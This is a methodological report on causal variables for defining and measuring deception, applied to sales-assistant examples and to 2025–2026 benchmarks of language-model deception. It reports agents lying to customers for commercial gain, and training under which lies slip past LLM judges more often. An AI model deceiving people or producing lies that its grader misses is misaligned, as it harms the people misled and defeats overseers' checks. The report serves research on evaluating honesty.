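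Sahbane and colleagues call their check sound and complete because it tries every setting, of which there are two in the war game and six in the number game. But the check covers only the proposition that the user supplies. Suppose a sender in the number game misleads the target only when X = 1, by naming 2. A check of φ = "X is 1" would miss this, because the target believes that X is 2. The user would have to run the check for each of the three numbers.

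The search also needs a finite list of settings, and each setting, together with the policies, must fix every variable. If the list consists of all combinations of the background factors, those factors must be able to combine freely, as X and Y do. Within each setting, the intention step overrides the target's decision and the belief step gives the target an observation that it never gets in play, so the program computes payoffs and choices for situations that don't occur in play. In these two games every such situation is possible. For example, all 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations of X, Y, signal and bet in the number game can happen. But a program can't detect an impossible combination and would return a verdict anyway, so the modeller has to check the table first.

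As Sahbane and colleagues say, their games are so simple that one can find the best policies on paper. Each game has a single round, and the target's policy never changes. An exhaustive search might become intractable in larger problems, so they suggest sampling the settings instead. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and they don't know whether it converges to good policies in general.

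Later experiments with language models have mostly used simpler criteria. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) still lists every feasible combination of announcements in small games, but it counts a lie whenever an agent's action differs from its announcement, without testing for belief or intention. *Four Bridges* (2026) gives one agent private information, lets the agents write to each other freely and has a language model classify their behaviour. Nobody can list every setting for free-form conversation, so the exhaustive check of 2023 can't be used there.

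## A variable for whether the statement is true

The war game has no node for whether the sender's signal is true. Nobody can change whether a statement is true without changing either the statement or the fact it describes. If a model treats all three as separately settable variables, conclusions drawn from it about an agent's reasons can depend on an event that could never happen. Anyone who studies honesty will still be tempted to add the node, because evaluations of honesty count false statements.

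### Eight combinations, four of them impossible

Suppose a sales assistant tells customers whether a car's brakes work. Let X be 1 if the brakes work and 0 if they fail. Let M be 1 if the assistant says they work and 0 if it says they fail. To keep the table short, the assistant always says one or the other. A third variable, F, is 1 if the message is false and 0 if it is true, so F = |M − X|. The table is my own.

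| X: brakes work | M: "they work" | F: message is false | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes: the assistant admits the fault |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No: the message matches the fact |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No: the message contradicts the fact |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes: the assistant hides the fault |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No: the message contradicts the fact |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes: the assistant runs down a sound car |
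| 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes: the assistant recommends a sound car |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No: the message matches the fact |

The four rows are empty because the variables are logically dependent. But any two of the variables pass the test by themselves, as with the two switches and the variable for whether they match.

A modeller can therefore keep any two of the three variables and define the third from them. Most models keep the fact and the message. *When Less is More* (2025), a study of how deception evolves, instead keeps the fact and whether the message is false. A sender privately sees a coin toss and chooses to lie or tell the truth. The toss and the choice determine the message. The sender gains if the receiver believes a lie or disbelieves the truth, and loses otherwise. All four combinations of toss and choice are possible, so this set of variables is sound.

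The drawback of using a variable for whether the statement is true is that the message is then derived from that variable and the coin, so "make the sender say heads" could mean turning the coin over or switching from a lie to the truth. The payoffs depend only on whether the sender lies and whether the receiver believes the report, so the game can be described without the message. But a receiver who always guesses heads believes the report "heads" and disbelieves the report "tails", so a single choice between believing and disbelieving, made without regard to the message, can't describe him.

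### Two ways to make a statement true

Suppose the brakes fail and the assistant says that they work, so F = 1. To find out how the falsehood affected the customer, an investigator asks what would have happened if F had been 0. Suppose also that the customer buys the car if and only if the assistant says that the brakes work. Buying is worth 3 to him if they work and −5 if they fail, and not buying is worth 0 (own working).

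| Case | X | M | F | Customer | Worth to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 1 | 1 | Buys | −5 |
| F set to 0 by changing the message | 0 | 0 | 0 | Doesn't buy | 0 |
| F set to 0 by repairing the brakes | 1 | 1 | 0 | Buys | 3 |

Changing the message stops the sale and saves the customer 5. Repairing the brakes does not stop the sale and is worth 8 to him. Setting F to 0 could mean either change, so whether the falsehood caused the sale depends on which one is meant.

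Spirtes and Scheines give the standard example of this problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. They suppose that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and another, HDL, prevents it, but researchers measure only the total. In their invented numbers, a medium total gives a 0.1 chance of heart disease if HDL is high and LDL is low, and a 0.8 chance if HDL is low and LDL is high. The population's average risk is about 0.48 (own working), so changing somebody's total cholesterol to "medium" might help or harm them.

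They consider how one could truthfully answer someone who asks for the effect of a medium total. One could give the whole range, 0.1 to 0.8, average over the possibilities using prior probabilities, or answer "can't tell". Giving one number without a warning would be misleading, but a randomized trial would do just that, because its results would not show that they depended on the particular diet. A trial of falsehood has the same weakness. If the experimenters keep the cars the same and vary only what the assistant says, they measure the 5 and learn nothing about the 8.

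An ambiguous instruction can still have a definite effect on some outcomes. Spirtes and Scheines describe a variant in which heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so every way of reaching a medium total gives a risk of 0.3. The model's two other diseases, one caused by HDL and one by LDL, still depend on how the total is reached. Similarly, if somebody pays the assistant 1 for every false statement, whatever its content, the effect of F on the payment is definite, but its effect on the customer is still ambiguous.

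*Lost in Aggregation* (2026), which concerns variables that sum up several components, points out a further ambiguity: an intervention might cut the components off from their own causes, or merely make them add up to the right total. The difference matters for F if the assistant checks the brakes before it speaks. Suppose a mechanic repairs the brakes before the check. An assistant that always says "they work" now speaks the truth, so F becomes 0. An assistant that always says the opposite of what it finds switches to "they fail", so F remains 1. To set F to 0 by way of the brakes, the investigator must also hold the message fixed.

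*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) has modellers state how they would carry out each intervention on a summary variable. For example, they might say that they would change total cholesterol only by prescribing certain diets. A modeller could likewise stipulate that setting F to 0 always means changing the message. That removes the ambiguity but makes F redundant, since "set F to 0" now just means "make M equal to X".

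### An agent paid for false reports

In the next example (own working), choosing the wrong variables changes a conclusion about intention. A fair coin sets X to 0 or 1. An agent sees X and reports M, which is also 0 or 1. The agent earns 1 if the report is false and 0 if it is true.

| Policy | Pay when X = 0 | Pay when X = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary: report the opposite of X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
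| Always report 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always report 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Honest: report X | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent adopts the contrary policy, and the modeller gives F a node between the decision and the payment, with arrows from X and M to F and from F to U, and U = F. To determine whether the agent intends its reports to be false, the intention test checks whether the honest policy would be as good as the contrary policy if we guaranteed the outcome that the contrary policy brings about, F = 1. The honest policy earns 0 without a guarantee, 0.5 if we guarantee F = 1 for one result of the toss, and 1 if we guarantee it for both. The contrary policy also earns 1, and no smaller guarantee makes the honest policy match it, so by this test the agent intends the falsehood whichever way the coin lands.

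The verdict rests on the figure of 1, which is the pay for an honest report that is false. When X = 1, the honest agent reports 1, and the guarantee makes that report false without changing X or M. This combination is the last row of the first table, and it is impossible. The verdict still sounds right because an agent that earns money by saying false things presumably wants them to be false.

Choosing a different alternative policy doesn't help. In any given setting, if the alternative makes the same report as the contrary policy, guaranteeing F = 1 adds nothing. If it makes the honest report, guaranteeing F = 1 makes a true statement count as false. The guarantee therefore changes the comparison only by using an impossible row.

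If F is only a name for "M differs from X", the modeller had no more reason to write U = F than U = |M − X|. The two equations give the same value of U in all four situations that can arise. Under the second, the arrows into U come from X and M, and F affects nothing. Guaranteeing F = 1 then leaves the honest agent with U = 0, so by the test the agent does not intend the falsehood. The result therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of equation, as the effect of Martha's "hello" on the sleeping child did.

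Without F, the graph has arrows from X to M and from both to U, with no variable between the decision and the payment. By the path condition that Ward and colleagues proved, the agent can then intend only the report and the payment. It does intend both, just as an agent in the war game intended its own decision and utility. The agent intends to report 1 when X = 0 and to report 0 when X = 1. A reader will conclude that the agent means to report falsely, and I see no reason to disagree, but the formal test doesn't establish this, because it applies to variables and "M differs from X" is a formula.

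An honest report can become false, as when an agent reports heads and someone then turns the coin over. A model of this case should have two variables for the coin, one for each time. Halpern and Hitchcock likewise recommend separate variables for the May and June fires when a camper will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and his unattended campfire will start a fire if he goes. With a single variable for "there is a fire", his trip requires that there be no fire but also causes one, so the equations have no solution.

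Two variables for the coin make an honest but outdated report possible, but they don't fix the verdict. Nobody turns the coin under the contrary policy, so guaranteeing that the later coin has its value under that policy changes nothing. The agent can't intend how the coin lies, just as the sender in the war game couldn't intend its own type.

### The grader's record

A defender of F has a better reply. Some process has to get the money to the agent. Perhaps a grader compares the report with the coin and writes down "true" or "false", and a paymaster reads the verdict. Let G be 1 if the recorded verdict is "false". G describes a separate event, a mark on paper or a value in a file, which a clerk can alter without changing the coin or the report. All eight combinations of X, M and G are therefore possible. The four rows that were empty for F now describe mistakes, in which the grader marks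 a true report false or a false one true.

The arithmetic of the intention test is unchanged. With G = 1 guaranteed for both results of the toss, the honest policy earns 1, so the agent intends the verdict "false". But that 1 is now the pay for an honest report that a grader has wrongly marked false, which could happen in practice. The choice between U = G and U = |M − X| is also now a factual question about whether the paymaster goes by the record or looks at the coin himself. One could test this by altering a record and seeing whether the pay changes. And "set G to 0" now has one meaning, which is to change the record and leave everything else alone.

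However, the agent intends the mark. Whether it intends the falsehood depends on how well the grader grades, and he can fail in two ways that matter here (own working).

Suppose first that the grader gets one verdict in ten wrong, at random. The contrary policy now earns 0.9 and the honest one 0.1. If we guarantee the verdict "false" in rounds where the grader is right, the honest policy earns 0.55 if we do it for one result of the toss and 1 if we do it for both. So the agent intends the verdict in nine rounds out of ten. In the tenth, it makes an equally false statement for the same reason, but the grader judges it true, and under the test the agent intends no verdict.

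A biased grader is worse. Suppose he marks every report of 1 as false and every report of 0 as true, whatever the coin shows. The best policy is to report 1 every time, which earns 1 although half of the reports are true. If we compare this policy with always reporting 0, which earns nothing, the agent intends the mark "false" on both results of the toss, even when its report is true. A model with G and no check on the grader would wrongly imply that this agent intends to lie.

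Whether the grader is right can't be set as a separate variable. "The grader is right" means that G agrees with F, and F comes from X and M, so this variable would be derived as well. Adding it as a fourth variable would give sixteen combinations, eight of them impossible. One can still count how often graders are right, just as one can count false reports.

### How evaluations of 2025 and 2026 code false claims

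Some current evaluations of language models compute falsity from two recorded values, and others have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the statement is false.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) compares 18 models in two-player games where each player has two moves and one sends the other a message. The message doesn't affect the payoffs directly. A trial counts as misrepresentation if the model announces one move, or claims to have made it already, and actually makes the other. It counts as deception only if the mismatch also benefits the model. This measure of falsity is a derived variable, which is harmless here because the experimenters never need to set it. They vary the payoffs and the timing of the message, then count the mismatches.

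Counting mismatches loses some information, since F = 1 covers two different kinds of falsehood. Shkolnikov separates them for a model that may have traded on insider information. He considers each combination of whether the trade took place and which report the model's scores favour before any word is selected. The scores matter because random selection can produce a false answer from a model that leaned towards the true one. Denying a trade that took place protects the gains, while admitting to one that didn't brings no benefit. Only favouring the false denial suggests deceit, and a modeller who kept F but discarded X and M couldn't tell which falsehood had occurred. Like F, his measure is derived from other variables, in this case the trade and the favoured report.

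*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, in which a customer-service agent reads a written policy and a customer's record, and has a commercial reason to deny what the customer is owed. In 64 of the 112 cases the customer is entitled to the remedy, and in the other 48 the agent is right to refuse. The sentence "you don't qualify" is false in the first group and true in the second, so switching between the groups changes F by changing the fact. The prompts either supply the commercial motive, order the agent to lie, or do neither, and they can change F only by changing the message. A bare instruction to "vary falsity" doesn't distinguish these two ways of changing F. The deception rate is calculated from only the 64 cases where the customer is entitled to the remedy.

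After each conversation, a GPT-5.1 judge makes a separate record of whether the agent made a false claim and quotes the claim. Ordinary code then accepts the verdict only if the quotation matches a line the agent wrote. This check catches invented quotations but not cases where the judge quotes correctly and misreads the policy. To catch those, the researchers rely on comparing the judge with human annotators.

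The benchmark also limits which claims it scores. Before the conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and only the cases it answers correctly count. The question covers only the entitlement, so if the agent later invents a fee or a deadline, the earlier answer doesn't show that it knew the claim was false. The researchers assess such claims separately, against the rate of false claims when the agent has no motive to lie. This restriction is sensible, but the headline rate covers only false claims about entitlements, so an agent that told the truth about entitlements and lied about fees would look better than it should.

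The benchmark also has variables for whether the customer detects the lie and whether the agent withheld the remedy. Nobody can detect a lie that wasn't told, so "no lie, detected" is impossible by definition, and the researchers rightly compute the detection rate over lies only. (A customer can be suspicious of an honest agent, but that is a different variable.) The program checks the simulated company's state to determine whether the agent withheld the remedy, and merely claiming to have issued the refund doesn't count, so what the agent says and what it does can vary separately.

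Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, use a judge more broadly. Their benchmark has 1,532 pairs of tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflicting goals. The prompt and the tool outputs give the agent the facts. For example, a tool may report that a file doesn't exist, and the agent may still claim to have downloaded it. Claude Fable 5 reads the whole record of messages and actions and labels it "deceptive" or "non-deceptive".

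This label is also a separate record, and it covers more than false statements. An agent that omits a failure hasn't asserted anything, so there is no M to compare with X, and F as defined above has no value. Xu and colleagues also define the discrepancy as being between what the agent expresses and either the information it has or the actual state of the environment. The agent's information could differ from the actual state if a tool returned a wrong answer, but their injected tool failures all come with explicit error messages, so the two agree in those tasks.

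On 100 instances, each rated by five people, the judge agreed with the combined human verdict in 97. The disagreements were mostly about concealment, to which the judge was more sensitive. An error rate of 3% matters more when the deception rate being measured is low (own working). GPT 5.6-Sol has a neutral deception rate of 1.5% on the long-horizon tasks, so if the judge were too strict on 3% of those records, its mistakes could account for the whole rate. With the added inducements the rate is 47.81%, and errors of that size could not explain the increase. I would trust the increases but be wary of ranking models by their neutral rates when these are around 2%.

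| Evaluation | What stands for the fact | What stands for the statement | Falsity measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* | The move made | The move announced | Derived: mismatch between the two |
| Shkolnikov | Whether the trade took place | The report the model's scores favour | Derived: mismatch, split by whether it pays |
| KnownLieBench | Policy and customer record | The agent's words, quoted | Separate record: judge's verdict, with a quotation check |
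| Xu and colleagues | Task facts and tool outputs | All messages and actions | Separate record: judge's label |

The difference matters most when an evaluation becomes a source of reward, because the model is then in the position of the agent paid by a grader. KnownLieBench also served as a training signal. Training for honesty lowered the deception rate under a commercial motive. Training that graded models on deception didn't make them lie more often under that motive, but their lies succeeded more often in conversations without it. When a judge's verdict sets the reward, training favours whatever produces the rewarded verdict, so a fall in the measured rate could mean fewer lies or lies that the judge misses. To tell which, human annotators would have to read a sample of the trained model's conversations, because the judge's accuracy on lies told before training may not carry over to lies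 told afterwards.

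## A variable for the listener's false belief

A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but deceiving someone requires that they hold a false belief. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the philosophical definitions. Traditionally, to deceive people is to intentionally give them a false belief that one knows or thinks to be false. The word "intentionally" excludes accidents, such as Mahon's example in which Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects to hear about C. S. Lewis.

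Deception also doesn't require a false statement. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. A variable for whether the statement is false equals 0 here, so it can't represent what John believes. A modeller who follows the traditional definition will therefore want a variable for the listener's false belief.

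### "Falsely believes" and "knows"

Let φ again be "the brakes work", and let X be 1 if φ is true. Let N be 1 if the customer falsely believes φ, and let K be 1 if he knows φ. I worked out the table myself.

| X: brakes work | N: falsely believes φ | K: knows φ | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes: he doesn't believe that they work |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No: nobody can know what is false |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes: he has fallen for the sales talk |
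| 0 | 1 | 1 | No: nobody can know what is false |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes: he doubts it, or has made a lucky guess |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes: he has tested the brakes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No: his belief would be true |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No: his belief would be true |

The variables in this set are even less separately settable than the fact, the message and the message's falsity. Any two of those three could take every combination of values, but N and K each restrict the fact on their own. If N = 1 the brakes must fail, and if K = 1 they must work.

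The fix is to add a variable B that is 1 if the customer believes φ, whether or not φ is true. All four combinations of X and B are possible, and the customer falsely believes φ when X = 0 and B = 1. A customer who guesses correctly has a true belief but not knowledge, so a modeller who needs to represent knowledge could add a variable for the customer's evidence, such as whether he has read a mechanic's report.

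Keeping N, the variable for the listener's false belief, in the model makes some instructions absurd. Suppose the brakes work, the customer believes they work, and an investigator asks what would happen if that belief were false. To set N to 1, the investigator would have to disable the brakes.

### What a deceiver is after

"Intentionally cause a false belief" can mean that the deceiver intends the listener to hold a belief that happens to be false, or that the deceiver intends the belief to be false. Mahon quotes a definition by the philosopher Thomas Carson that adopts the first reading. Under this definition, one person deceives another by intentionally causing them to believe p, where p is false and the deceiver does not believe p. The definition requires p to be false but does not require the deceiver to intend that it be false.

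Two of Mahon's examples show why this is attractive. In one, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real one lives, to make sure that Evelyn believes she is seeing a rabbit. Evelyn sees the fake, so Alyce has deceived her, though Alyce would have been just as content if Evelyn had seen the real one. In the other, Michael doesn't know whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. On Carson's definition he deceives her, although he doesn't believe that the bridge is dangerous.

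Some deceivers want the listener's belief to be false, and the intention test can distinguish them from other deceivers without a variable for falsity (own working). Suppose the brakes work in half of the cars, an assistant knows which ones, and the customer believes whatever the assistant says. A selling assistant earns 1 if the customer believes the brakes work, while a contrary assistant earns 1 if the customer's belief is wrong.

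| Assistant | Best policy, which earns 1 | Honest policy earns | Smallest guarantee that raises honesty to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Always say "they work" | 0.5 | He believes "they work" when they fail |
| Contrary | Say the opposite of the fact | 0 | He believes "they work" when they fail and "they fail" when they work |

Both assistants deceive a customer whose brakes fail, but only the contrary one also intends the customer to hold a wrong belief when the brakes work. Every guarantee in the table involves setting the customer's belief without changing the car's condition, so no figure depends on an impossible combination of values.

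### Falsity as a condition to check

The three-part definition that Sahbane and colleagues applied to the war game follows Carson's pattern, except that the sender intends to bring about the target's decision rather than its belief. A guarantee applies only to the decision. The belief test changes what the target observes but not the fact. The setting determines whether φ is false, so nobody has to set φ.

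This split keeps the variables sound but loses part of the traditional idea of deception. Suppose (own example) that a customer already believes, wrongly, that a car's brakes work. The seller knows they don't, says nothing about them, and offers a discount that persuades the customer to buy. The seller intends the purchase. The customer acts as though he had seen working brakes, and would refuse to buy if he saw that they fail. All three conditions hold, so by this definition the seller deceives him about the brakes, although the seller did nothing to produce the belief.

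On some of the broader definitions in Mahon's survey, letting a false belief stand counts as deceiving. A modeller who disagrees can add a fourth condition, that the target would not have believed φ if the sender had followed the reference policy. Offering the discount then no longer counts as deceiving, because the customer believes the brakes are sound with or without it. Hiding a mechanic's report still counts if the reference policy is to hand it over. The weak sender in the war game also counts as deceiving, since an honest retreat would have led to an attack. The new condition compares two policies and needs no new variable.

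### The spy and the minefield

The contrary assistant intends the listener to hold one belief in one situation and the opposite belief in the other. Ward and colleagues designed their definition to cover such cases, including the spy who wants the submarines to go to the mines, whether the mines are to the east or the west.

For my own calculation, suppose that the mines are equally likely to be on either side, that the submarines go where the spy directs them, and that he earns 1 if they reach the mines. His policy of pointing to the mines earns 1. The honest policy, pointing to the clear side, earns the following under different guarantees.

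| What is guaranteed | Honest policy earns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The submarines go east, wherever the mines are | 0.5 |
| They go east when the mines are east | 0.5 |
| They go east when the mines are east, and west when the mines are west | 1 |

No single direction covers what the spy intends, which is "go east" in settings where the mines are east and "go west" where they are west. Ward and colleagues handle this with a contextual intervention, which fixes a variable in chosen settings and leaves its equation unchanged in the others.

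The list of settings replaces a variable for "the submarines go to the mines". That variable would be derived, and somebody could set it to 1 by moving the mines. The list uses only the direction and the position of the mines, which can take all four combinations. The model needs no variable for falsity either. When the mines are east, the submarines act as though they had seen mines in the west, so the spy deceives them about "the mines are in the west". In the other settings he deceives them about the opposite proposition.

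Under an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, as Ward and colleagues restate it, an agent intends the fixed outcome that would be best for it on average. If the mines are east six times in ten, the spy would earn an average of 0.6 if the submarines always went east and 0.4 if they always went west (own calculation). By that definition he intends only "go east", even on the days when he sends them west into the mines.

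Ward and colleagues add that some signals may not arrive, in which case the submarines pick a direction at random. If one signal in five is lost, the spy's policy earns 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the honest policy earns 0.1 (own working). The honest policy also earns 0.9 if the two directions are guaranteed only where the signal arrives. So when the signal is lost and the submarines happen to head for the mines, they do what the spy wants, but he doesn't intentionally cause it. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that would have been the same under all its policies.

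### Where a list of settings is not enough

The spy's list works because the mines vary for reasons outside his control. Suppose instead (own working) that he lays the mines himself in the east and directs the submarines there. There is now only one setting. Under the test, he intends the mines to be in the east if the alternative is laying them in the west and still signalling "east". He also intends the submarines to go east if the alternative is signalling "west", towards the clear side. But having both in the west would have suited him equally well, because he cares only that the two match. No list with one value per setting can express that.

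Facts that can't vary cause a similar problem. Suppose an AI tutor tells a student that 391 is prime, although it is 17 × 23. The tutor may want the student to believe that 391 is prime, or it may want the student to be wrong. Separating these aims, as with the selling and contrary assistants, would require a setting in which 391 is prime, which is impossible. The modeller can instead pick the number at random and see whether the tutor also calls prime numbers composite.

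When a deceiver is mistaken, it matters whether the model represents the actual world or his beliefs about it. Suppose the spy's information is wrong one time in ten (own working). In a model of the actual world, the smallest sufficient guarantee covers only the settings in which he is right. This implies that when he wrongly thinks the mines are east and sends the submarines there, he does not intend them to go east, which seems wrong. Ward and colleagues avoid this by having the model represent the agent's beliefs about the world.

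They also need that reading for another case. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis believes the two are different people and that either could die without the other, but in reality the uncle can't die while the pedestrian lives. A joint-settings table for intentions therefore has to make clear whose beliefs it describes, since a combination can be possible according to the agent's beliefs but impossible in reality.

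Deception then needs both models, because whether the listener's belief is false depends on the world. Mahon recounts a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but says that he is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him and release Ibbieta. By the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied but did not deceive the guards about where Gris was.

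### Belief that differs from the speaker's

The formal definition in *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), would classify the case differently. It requires that the listener's action bring the speaker an actual or potential gain, that the action be a rational response to the listener's belief, and that this belief not match the speaker's, though it may be true. The table (own working) compares only what each definition requires of the beliefs, assuming its other conditions hold.

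| Brakes work | Speaker believes they work | Listener believes they work | Traditional definition | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | Deception | Deception |
| No | Yes | No | No | Deception |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Deception |
| Yes | Yes | No | Deception | Deception |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

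All eight combinations are possible, because either party can be wrong. The definitions disagree in the two rows where the speaker is mistaken and the listener ends up with the truth. Ibbieta's case belongs there. The guards' belief differed from his, they acted on it sensibly, and he went free, so under the formal definition he deceived them. But Chen and colleagues also describe deception as inducing false beliefs, and for sustained deception they require that the listener's beliefs keep diverging from reality. An evaluator has to choose one version, because the two classify an AI system with wrong information differently.

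Leaving out the fact means the model uses only the two beliefs, so an evaluator can apply it where nobody knows the truth, if there is some way to learn what the AI system believes. But the mismatch between the beliefs is itself a derived variable, so the effect of removing it can depend on which belief changes. Suppose the speaker thinks the brakes fail and the customer buys because he thinks they work. Changing the customer's mind removes the mismatch and stops the sale. Convincing the speaker that the brakes work also removes the mismatch, but does not necessarily stop the sale.

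The definition also omits intention. Shkolnikov contrasts a model that repeats a misconception because training made the false sentence likely with one that favours the sentence because it misleads. Chen and colleagues try to separate such cases by observable signs: the signal becomes more likely as the speaker gains more from it, it recurs in similar contexts, and experiments show that it changes the listener's belief and action to the speaker's benefit. An evaluator can use these signs to tell a strategy from an accident, but must also vary the fact to tell the selling assistant from the contrary one.

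### Belief computed from the message

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, keep the fact and calculate the belief. In one of their four tasks, a language model tries to persuade another to view a house. The house has five features, such as whether it is big, and the seller can describe each one truly or falsely or leave it out. The formal listener is naive and assumes that any stated feature is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small chance of error. If b is the listener's probability that the house is big, Bayes' rule gives this new value after the seller says "big":

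b′ = (1 − ε)b / ((1 − ε)b + ε(1 − b))

With b = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the belief rises to 0.9. It falls to 0.1 after "not big" and stays at 0.5 after silence, if silence carries no information. The next table (own working) pairs each message with each belief.

| Message | Belief 0.1 | Belief 0.5 | Belief 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not big" | Bayes' rule | He wasn't listening | He trusts a flattering advert more |
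| Silence | A neighbour says it is small | Bayes' rule | A neighbour says it is big |
| "Big" | He trusts a neighbour who says it is small | He wasn't listening | Bayes' rule |

Each cell can go with a big house or a small one, which makes 18 combinations. All are possible if the belief is a state of the listener and Bayes' rule describes how messages normally change it. In Abdulhai and colleagues' formal model, the listener carries its belief from one turn to the next and its policy chooses an action based on that belief, so a programmer could overwrite the belief between turns. If "belief" only means the output of Bayes' rule, the message and the starting values determine it, and 12 of the 18 combinations are impossible.

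One could still get a belief of 0.9 after "not big" by changing the formula's inputs. The listener could start out almost certain that the house is big, with b = 81/82, or could think the seller is a habitual liar, with ε = 0.9. If the seller then says that there is a garage, and the listener had no prior view about it, the listener's belief in the garage rises to 0.9 in the first case and falls to 0.1 in the second. "Set the belief to 0.9" is therefore an ambiguous intervention unless the belief is a separate variable in the model.

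The experiments measure beliefs with a separate language model rather than the formula. The model reads the conversation and reports what the listener believes. That report is a record, like the grader's verdict, and it can be wrong without changing the listener's belief.

Abdulhai and colleagues score belief misalignment as how much further the listener's beliefs are from the facts after the conversation than before it, divided by the number of things the speaker said. In 60 conversations that 20 people rated for deceptiveness, this score correlated with the ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements and 0.738 for a score of how far beliefs moved in either direction. People's judgements thus seem to follow the effect on the listener more closely than the falsity of the words, though with 60 conversations the gap between the two belief scores is too small to settle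 much.

Misalignment is also a sum, so a lie and a truth can cancel out (own working). Suppose the listener's belief starts at 0.5 for each of the five features of a small house with a garage. If the seller says only "it's big", the distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts rises from 2.5 to 2.9. If it also says "there's a garage", the distance returns to 2.5 and the score is 0, the same as for a seller that said nothing.

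Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to penalise misalignment and reduced it to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of the model. A seller could achieve part of such a reduction by adding true remarks around the same lie. Scoring each feature separately would show whether this happened.

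## The speaker's belief and the statement it is read from

Whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake depends on what the speaker believes. A true statement can also be dishonest, as when Sartre's prisoner tried to mislead the guards and accidentally told them the truth. In ordinary life the statement, the belief and the fact are three separate things. The statement and the belief are harder to separate if a modeller defines belief by behaviour and the speaker's only behaviour is speech, because then the statement is the only evidence of the belief.

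### Assertion, belief and fact

As before, X is whether a car's brakes work, and M is whether the sales assistant says they do. Let B be 1 if the assistant believes they work and 0 if it believes they fail. The table was worked out for this report.

| X: brakes work | B: believes they work | M: "they work" | Name | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Honest truth | It repeats an accurate inspection report |
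| 1 | 1 | 0 | Lie | It runs down a sound car to buy it cheaply |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Intended lie that happens to be true | The report lists a fault that isn't there, and it hides the fault |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Honest mistake | It repeats a report that lists a fault that isn't there |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Honest mistake | It repeats a report that missed the fault |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Intended lie that happens to be true | The report missed the fault, and it runs down the car |
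| 0 | 0 | 1 | Lie | It hides the fault |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Honest truth | It admits the fault |

All eight combinations of brakes, belief and statement are possible. A mechanic can change the brakes, a misprinted report can change the belief, and a compulsory sales script can change the statement, each without changing the other two. B needs a third value for an assistant that has no opinion about the brakes, and M needs one for an assistant that says nothing about them. All 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations are then possible too.

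In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) base their test of language models on these three quantities. In their terms, a model lies if it makes a statement that differs from its belief and intends the receiver to accept that statement. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false. A model with a false belief can therefore lie by making a true statement.

Honesty is whether M matches B, and accuracy is whether B matches X, so both are derived variables. A statement is true if the speaker is both honest and accurate, or neither. An evaluator who only counts true statements can therefore rank a frequent liar above an honest speaker (own working). Suppose one assistant is right about 90% of cars and says what it believes 80% of the time, whatever it believes. Its statements are true in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. An assistant that always says what it believes, but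 is right about only 70% of cars, makes true statements in 70% of cases.

### A speaker with one decision

Under the behavioural definition of belief from the war game, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had seen φ to be true, and would act differently otherwise. Let φ be "the brakes work". The assistant sees whether the brakes work, and its only decision is what to say. It has four possible policies (own working).

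| Policy | Says when they work | Says when they fail | Belief when they work | Belief when they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | "They work" | "They fail" | φ | not φ |
| Inverted | "They fail" | "They work" | φ | not φ |
| Always yes | "They work" | "They work" | neither | neither |
| Always no | "They fail" | "They fail" | neither | neither |

The inverted assistant says "they work" when it sees brakes that fail, and something else when it sees brakes that work. So when it says "they work" about a car whose brakes fail, it believes that they fail, and it is lying. The inference about its belief doesn't depend on what the words mean. If "they work" and "they fail" swapped meanings, the assistant would become truthful, but its beliefs would stay the same. This is a strength of the definition, because a consistent liar's beliefs can still be identified from what he says.

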